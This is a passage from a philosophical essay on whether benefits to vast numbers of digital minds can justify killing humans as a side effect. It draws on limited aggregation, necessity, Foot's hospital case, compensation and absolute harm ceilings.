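In the computing complex case, the humans and the digital minds never swap roles. Each time the engineers cancel version A, they save 1,000 humans and every digital mind loses a minute. Repeating this decision never leaves everyone worse off, because the humans gain every time. A policy of building would benefit only the digital minds. Parfit's argument would apply if the roles were sometimes reversed, so that digital minds died for small human benefits, or if each complex also made its human neighbours' lives a little longer.

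Even without rotation, repetition can weaken the humans' case, because the minds' losses build up. After 2.1 million cancellations, each of the trillion minds has missed about four years, which is a tenth of what a neighbour loses and so enough to count on the illustrative threshold used earlier. If one authority considered all 2.1 million complexes as a single plan, limited aggregation would permit it to kill 2.1 billion people, although it forbids each complex taken separately. Doubts about the value of scattered minutes would help the humans, but less so if the extra minutes came consecutively and gave each mind an unbroken stretch of life.

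### Horton's objections

Joe Horton has argued that such inconsistencies are fatal to limited aggregation, which he calls partial aggregation. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, reconstructs one of his arguments with patients on hospital wards, where lost limbs count against a death but lost fingers don't. We should save five people's limbs rather than one life, and save a thousand people's fingers rather than prevent a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the wards merge, we must either save the life and prevent the hundred cases of paraplegia, or save all the limbs and fingers. We should now choose the group that includes the dying person, even though both parts of that group lost when the wards were separate.

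Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation reverses some verdicts in this way, but denies that this is a disaster. A football team can lose even though each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position, because players affect each other's performance. Claims can interact too, since a claim against death may stop a claim about a finger from counting. Hart rejects versions in which adding more and stronger claims to the winning side can make it lose, but those versions are avoidable. The reply is reasonable, although it means a regulator might have to approve two facilities separately and then reject a plan to build both.

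Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no adequate partially aggregative view is possible. The chimney case can illustrate the problem. Suppose a small device gives 1,000 minds a pleasant minute and exposes one person to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If we may drive to a pharmacy to relieve a headache, we may presumably switch on the device. For the same reason, it seems permissible to switch on each of a billion such devices, each exposing a different person. But together the devices do exactly what the complex does in version A with the tall chimney, so someone who permits each device and forbids the complex seems to forbid doing all at once what he permits one device at a time.

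Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, points out that the argument needs three principles linking single choices to series of choices: each choice has the same status in a series as it would have alone, a series is permissible if every step is, and we may bring about the result of a permissible series all at once. Wu shows that these principles would cause trouble for limited aggregation even without risk, and argues that they conflict with other ordinary judgments. For example, nobody has to give up a zillionth of a dollar so that one stranger can gain a dollar, but it would be wrong to refuse to give up one dollar so that a zillion strangers can gain a dollar each. Someone who permissibly refused each of a zillion tiny sacrifices would therefore end up with a result that she could not permissibly choose all at once.

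A utilitarian can answer that we are obliged to give up the zillionth of a dollar. Most people will find Wu's judgment more plausible, and anyone who accepts it already has to reject at least one of Horton's linking principles. The reply to Horton is therefore strong, but it leaves open when we should stop switching on the devices, and without an answer a firm could do in small steps what it isn't permitted to do all at once.

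Walen (2020), in *Risks and Weak Aggregation*, suggests a distinction that may help. A policy-maker who merely affirms that individual choices are permissible doesn't need to take a separate view of the total risk. One who regulates because many such choices together have created a problem is herself acting, and should assess her regulation as her own act. An authority that expected a billion applications for devices could therefore judge them together, ex post if that is the appropriate view, and refuse them because about 1,000 people would die. In any case, the engineers aren't making a billion separate choices, because they are deciding whether to build one power plant.

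## What else protects humans from side-effect harm?

Any reading of proportionality that permits the dam engineers to drown one person to save a million probably also permits the computing complex's engineers to kill 1,000 neighbours to save a trillion digital minds. But an act can pass every test of proportionality and still be wrong, for instance if the agent could have achieved the same good without killing anyone.

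### The least harmful way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding to Mangan's four conditions a requirement that agents try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) goes further. He thinks soldiers must not intend civilian deaths and must also accept risks to themselves to reduce the number.

*Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban 2011) retells Walzer's case of Frank Richards, a First World War soldier who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though any Germans inside could then have come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards did no more than we should expect of a soldier. Luban observes that without such a demand, soldiers could escape blame by adjusting their intentions and then doing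 what they were going to do anyway.

The engineers looked for a cleaner design and an emptier site and found neither, but Walzer would ask which options they rejected. If a filter would have stopped the fumes but used a tenth of the plant's power, they did have a cleaner design. They could also pay the neighbours to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the rules of war require armies to warn civilians and, where feasible, to move those under their control away from military targets, yet philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber never mention either duty. It would be easy to overlook the same duties in the case of the computing complex, where moving 1,000 people would cost very little compared with a plant that runs a trillion minds.

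Digital minds may also be able to wait. If the engineers can store a mind and restart it later, they can pause all trillion until someone builds a clean plant, and none would notice the gap. Most real versions of the complex would probably be unjustified because a less harmful option like this exists, so nobody would have to ask whether the deaths were proportionate.

Philosophers call this requirement necessity and distinguish it from proportionality. McMahan's *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016) explains that proportionality compares the harm an act causes with the harm it prevents, while necessity compares the act with other ways of achieving the same aim. An act can pass either test and fail the other. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* gives the example of a war whose benefits justify its destruction, although diplomacy would have achieved the same benefits. A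 different war might be the only way to achieve some good that isn't worth the destruction.

### How much must the agents give up?

If a filter had no downside, the engineers would have to fit it. Suppose it would save 990 of the 1,000 neighbours in version B but use some of the plant's power, so that each digital mind would gain slightly less than its 40 extra years of life. The filter would save 39,600 human life-years. With *k* at 10, the engineers may leave it out if it would shorten the digital minds' lives by a total of 396,000 years or more, which is about 12.5 seconds for each of a trillion minds.

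McMahan shows that necessity can't be defined without weighing harm against success. Suppose soldiers can use a method that is certain to save 100 civilians but kills one bystander, or a method that kills no bystanders but has only an 80% chance of saving the 100. He doesn't think the bystander's death counts as unnecessary merely because a less harmful method exists. He also doesn't think soldiers must always choose the method most likely to succeed. If one method has a 99% chance of success and kills ten of the attackers, and another is certain to succeed but kills two bystanders, he thinks they should choose the first. McMahan concludes that necessity requires agents to choose the morally best of the proportionate options, and they can't do that without deciding how much harm a better chance of success justifies.

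So how one reads proportionality also affects necessity, though limited aggregation protects the neighbours more here than in version B. It couldn't block version B because each mind stood to lose 40 years, but the filter takes only seconds from each mind, which are trivial beside a neighbour's life. If a loss has to reach a tenth of 40 years to count, the engineers must fit the filter even if it takes almost four years from every mind, as long as they spread the loss evenly.

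Walzer's own limit is also demanding, since he thinks soldiers must accept risks roughly until any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy to repeat it. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew low, at greater risk to themselves, to kill fewer French civilians. By Walzer's standard, the Free French didn't have to send commandos on foot, who would have been more precise but would have had little chance of repeated success.

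His other example is the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, which was important to German work on an atomic bomb. In 1943 the Allies sent commandos, because bombers were more likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in a failed first attempt before a second team succeeded. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 civilians. Walzer thinks the target was important enough that those deaths would have been proportionate from the beginning, but that the Allies still had to try commandos first.

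By that standard, the engineers would have to keep giving up power for filters until the complex could barely operate. But Walzer is talking about soldiers, who take the risks themselves, whereas most of the burden of a filter would fall on the digital minds. One can argue that the minds should bear it because the plant would be killing people for their sake, though this goes beyond what Walzer says. He also allows urgency to lower the standard. A gas company working under his street owes him strict safety precautions, but it may relax them if a neighbouring street is about to explode.

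McMahan says just war theorists disagree about where soldiers' duty to accept greater risks ends, and Luban finds that the law does not specify how much risk they must take.

### Sharing with super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%, which suggests that digital minds could flourish without gravely harming humans. The humans' share could provide clean power and new homes, as well as the comfortable lives that Shulman and Bostrom envisage. Letting humanity perish to give digital minds the last 0.01% would cause immense harm for a proportionally tiny gain.

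But 0.01% of an astronomical total is still a vast amount. With *k* at 10, the formula *B* ≥ *kH* requires a benefit of 3.2 trillion life-years to justify the deaths of everyone on Earth. The last 0.01% of the resources would be worth that much if the total could support 32 quadrillion years of digital life, or 32,000 years for each of a trillion minds. Minds running at a thousand times human speed would live through those 32,000 years in 32 calendar years.

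Limited aggregation postpones the problem a little. If a loss must reach four years to count, then the loss to a mind that gives up 0.01% of a 32,000-year life doesn't count, because it is only 3.2 years. But if each mind could live for more than 40,000 years, losing 0.01% of that would count.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views, and a way to avoid conflict, so their case doesn't rest on such sums. Before anyone knows which side will prevail, both sides have reason to trade a chance of getting everything for a better chance of getting nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare the result to the way societies protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. This comparison is a better defence than the percentages alone, because we don't usually ask whether the money that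 supports an elderly person would produce more welfare elsewhere.

They think it will be harder to stop one side from trampling the other once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They recognise that designing minds to consent in advance might be objectionable in itself, as it would be for parents to engineer their children to be loyal.

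Humans would owe digital minds the same care. Luban discusses a dispute about whether Israeli soldiers must take the same risks for foreign civilians as for Israeli civilians. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin said no, except for foreigners under Israel's effective control. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied with cases where militants hold hostages in a captured kibbutz. The hostages are first Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American critics of Israel, and finally Lebanese villagers. The rescuers' duties seem the same in every case.

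We could extend the series to emulations of human brains and then to other digital minds. Someone who accepts that these minds matter as much as humans would need a reason to leave them out. Suppose a hospital for humans could run only by diverting power from a data centre, which would delete 1,000 digital minds. The hospital's managers would have to look for other power and pay more for it, as the engineers must.

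The same rule could burden humans far more than digital minds. Sparing every human might take a ten-thousandth of what digital minds have, while sparing a trillion digital minds could take almost everything humans own.

### Foot's hospital

Moral rights might protect the neighbours even when the engineers have no less harmful option. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes a small-scale case much like the computing complex. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect, since it would not help the hospital save the five. Yet Foot thinks we would be very reluctant to make the gas, and she presumes that the dead man's relatives could sue successfully.

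Foot compares the hospital with a doctor who gives a scarce drug to five patients rather than one, which seems acceptable although the one patient's death is also a side effect. Her tram case is closer to the hospital, because the driver kills someone. He can only steer a runaway tram from a track with five workers to a track with one. We readily agree that he should steer towards the one, whose death is again a side effect. Foot explains these verdicts by distinguishing the duty to avoid injuring people from the duty to help them. The doctor is only choosing whom to help. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as he can. The hospital would injure one patient to help five, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. For example, Foot points out that we may not commit murder even to feed our own starving children.

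Judith Jarvis Thomson altered the case so that a bystander can divert the trolley by throwing a switch. The bystander would kill nobody by walking away, so Foot's explanation no longer works, but most people still think it permissible to throw the switch. Thomson suggested that the bystander only moves an existing threat from more people to fewer, and doesn't infringe the one person's rights by throwing a switch. (The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that she later changed her mind and argued that the bystander should leave the trolley alone.)

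| Case | Where the danger comes from | What the agent would be doing for the five | Common verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tram driver | The tram he is driving | Not killing them | Permissible |
| Bystander at the switch | A trolley already heading for the five | Helping them | Permissible |
| Hospital gas | Fumes the hospital itself produces | Helping them | Wrong |

In all three cases the agent kills one person as a side effect of saving five, so double effect can't easily explain why the verdicts differ. A defender can't explain the difference by saying that five lives are too few to justify a death, as they would be with *k* at 10, because that would also forbid the driver to steer. To get both verdicts, *k* would have to be higher when an agent creates a new danger. The manuals' rule that a stronger duty requires a graver reason allows this, but the account then needs a separate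 theory of those duties.

Foot concludes that the distinction between means and side effects plays only a minor part in such judgments. That may go too far, because it might still be worse to kill the patient for his organs than to let the fumes kill him. But her case shows that an act can meet the usual conditions of double effect and still wrong the victim.

Like the hospital, the computing complex produces its own fumes, and in version A it merely benefits minds that would otherwise be fine. In version B, the answer depends on how the minds would be deleted. If they would stop because their power ran out, the engineers would be rescuing them in a way that also harms the neighbours. If a firm would have to shut them down itself, it might compare itself to the tram driver, because it would kill someone whatever it did. The neighbours could reply that a firm that stops supplying power it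 can't produce safely is only withdrawing aid.

The right also protects people less when the danger already exists. Suppose a toxic cloud from a distant accident were about to destroy a trillion digital minds, and the engineers could turn it towards a village of 1,000. Anyone who would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one would find it hard to object to turning the cloud, unless they gave digital minds much less weight than humans, or none.

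### Does the right have a limit?

Foot doesn't claim that it is always wrong to injure one person to help others, "whatever the balance of good and evil". She sets aside what we would be prepared to do if a great many people were involved. If making the hospital's gas would cure a plague and save a million people, many of those who condemned making it to save five would change their minds.

According to Hurka, on a non-absolutist view one may not kill an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save perhaps a hundred or a thousand. A right of this kind works much like a higher *k*, so the benefits in versions B, C and D of the complex could still override it.

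In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, Trumbull (2023), a US government legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, defends a firmer right to life, which people keep unless they do something morally relevant to lose it, such as becoming responsible for an unjust threat. Most philosophers agree that you may not save your own life by diverting a trolley onto a bystander. Trumbull sees no reason why an army may knowingly kill equally innocent civilians for a military advantage, and argues that civilians' right not to be killed is stronger than any right they may have not to be used for someone else's purposes.

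He also argues that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. Suppose two pilots are ordered to bomb the same munitions factory, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. One regrets this and the other is pleased. It would be odd if the same mission were permissible for one pilot and wrong for the other. A defender of double effect can answer that both pilots have the same plan, in which the children's deaths serve no purpose, and that being pleased by a side effect doesn't turn it into a means.

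If Trumbull is right, the engineers may not build any version of the complex, because the neighbours have done nothing to lose their right to life. But his argument doesn't support an absolute ban. He appeals to the difference between killing and letting die to explain why saving more lives can't justify killing a bystander. That difference gives us reason to require a stronger justification for killing, but not to rule it out however many would otherwise die. A lesser-evil justification could still override the victims' rights.

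Trumbull's view would also make nearly every bombing raid wrong, even against a genocidal enemy, if the attackers foresaw the death of one innocent civilian. He accepts that such attacks can be lawful without being morally justified, and he wouldn't abolish the legal rule of proportionality. He fears that states would respond to a legal ban on all incidental killing by widening the group of people they may attack directly. The neighbours could therefore use his argument as a moral objection to the complex, but not as a ready-made legal rule.

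If digital minds matter morally, the innocent among them would have the same right. It would be wrong to build a hospital for humans if its fumes would destroy a computer running 1,000 digital minds. Someone else's greater need wouldn't justify killing those minds, just as it wouldn't justify killing the neighbours.

However, a right against being harmed doesn't guarantee a right to be helped, and humans may one day need help more than digital minds do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if digital workers keep multiplying, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. If humans starved because they couldn't compete for work, nobody would have poisoned them, so a right modelled on Foot's hospital wouldn't protect them as it would from new power plants.

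### Compensation for justified harm

Even if the engineers have a sufficient reason to harm the neighbours, they might still owe them something. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, says that an agent who acts against someone's right *infringes* it if the act is justified and *violates* it if it isn't. In one example, a trolley will kill a dozen trapped people unless they throw a rock at a switch. That will divert the trolley onto another track, where it will sever the arm of a woman called J. They may throw the rock, but J can then demand compensation. Bazargan-Forward takes this as evidence that they wronged her even though they acted permissibly.

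People who didn't carry out a harm can still have a duty to compensate its victims. If the dozen had hired a bodyguard and authorised him to turn the switch, they would owe J compensation, because he acted for them and they benefited. The complex's owners and the digital minds who had authorised it would owe the neighbours compensation for similar reasons. It is less clear whether minds that received the benefits without being asked would owe anything.

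Paying the victims can help make a harm proportionate. Bazargan-Forward imagines that we can prevent two people's arms from being broken only by an act that breaks a third person's arm as a side effect. The act is presumably wrong, but paying the victim $200,000 might relieve enough of her suffering to make it permissible. Even so, payment can't cancel the whole harm. A victim might be indifferent between keeping her arm unbroken and having it broken for a large sum, but she has a right to make that choice herself, so the engineers' ability to pay doesn't by itself permit them to poison someone.

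Refusing to pay compensation also makes the original harm harder to justify. The lack of compensation counts against the act if the people who benefit could easily pay and the agent knows that they won't, but not if they are too poor to pay. An astronomically wealthy society couldn't claim to be too poor, so on this argument it would have a strong reason to set money aside for compensation before building anything that would make its neighbours ill.

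Compensation works much less well when the victims die. The engineers could support the neighbours' families, but this would compensate the families only for their own losses, and the 40,000 lost life-years would remain in the calculation. The engineers could also offer the neighbours money in advance, but that would amount to asking for their consent if they were free to refuse, and otherwise to paying them to die against their will.

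Digital victims might be easier to compensate than human ones. If a power cut stopped a digital mind but left an intact backup, its owners could restart it and give it extra years. This is a reason to take greater care to avoid killing humans, but it wouldn't apply if the digital mind had no backup or if the restored mind counted as a different individual.

A reciprocal duty to compensate could also ruin humans. If a human power plant deprived one super-beneficiary of a million good years, compensating it might cost more than everything the plant's human owners had. Bazargan-Forward limits the duty to payments that don't cost the payers disproportionately. Humans would need that limit, but digital minds could fairly complain that it left most of their losses uncompensated.

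### An absolute ceiling

A more direct way to stop vast benefits from justifying unlimited harm is to set a maximum. A side-effect harm would have to be proportionate and also stay below some ceiling, such as a million deaths or human extinction. This view rejects premise 4 of the original argument, because no ratio of good to harm would justify a harm above the ceiling.

A ceiling on deaths is hard to set. A ceiling of zero would stop the dam engineers from saving a million people, while one that ruled out only extinction would leave almost everyone unprotected. Any number in between looks arbitrary, since a million deaths are hardly different from a million and one. The ceiling would also need to cover several projects together, or firms could divide one catastrophe into many smaller ones. And if it applied to possible deaths, the slightest risk of disaster could rule out an otherwise harmless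 project.

Many moral rules draw somewhat arbitrary lines, and one can defend a ceiling on harm to humans as a precaution. Engineers could be wrong about whether their machines feel anything, in which case they would have killed millions of people for no benefit. A fixed limit would prevent a confident mistake from ending humanity, but it can also prevent people from acting when they are right.

Suppose a trillion digital minds will be in agony for the next 40 years, and the only way to relieve them would cause one more human death than an absolute ceiling allows. Defenders of the ceiling would have to tell these minds that their suffering could never justify the extra death, even if it were a million times worse.

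One could set the ceiling aside when the alternative is a catastrophe. Walzer allows a similar exception to the rule against attacking civilians in what he calls a "supreme emergency". He thinks Britain could permissibly bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when this was the only way to resist a Nazi victory, but he rejects the same excuse for Hiroshima. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, objects that the exception contradicts Walzer's own emphasis on rights and gives in to utilitarianism. An exception for digital suffering is open to the same objection. If the engineers may break the ceiling to prevent a great enough evil, someone has to decide which evils qualify, and a trillion deletions would be an obvious candidate.

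One could instead limit the exception to suffering. The ceiling would forbid mass killing for the sake of happier or longer digital lives, but not mass killing to end agony. This answers the hardest objection and fits the common view that relieving misery is more urgent than adding happiness. But the ceiling still wouldn't protect humans when a large population of digital minds was suffering, even if somebody had created that population carelessly.

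If digital minds had a ceiling too, it would matter how we measured it. If the ceiling were one million deaths on each side, humans could break it by switching off a single large data centre. A ceiling of 1% of each population would allow 80 million deaths among today's eight billion humans and ten billion among a trillion digital minds. If every option would break one ceiling or the other, as when a runaway machine can only be steered towards a city or a data centre, the ceilings wouldn't settle which way to steer.
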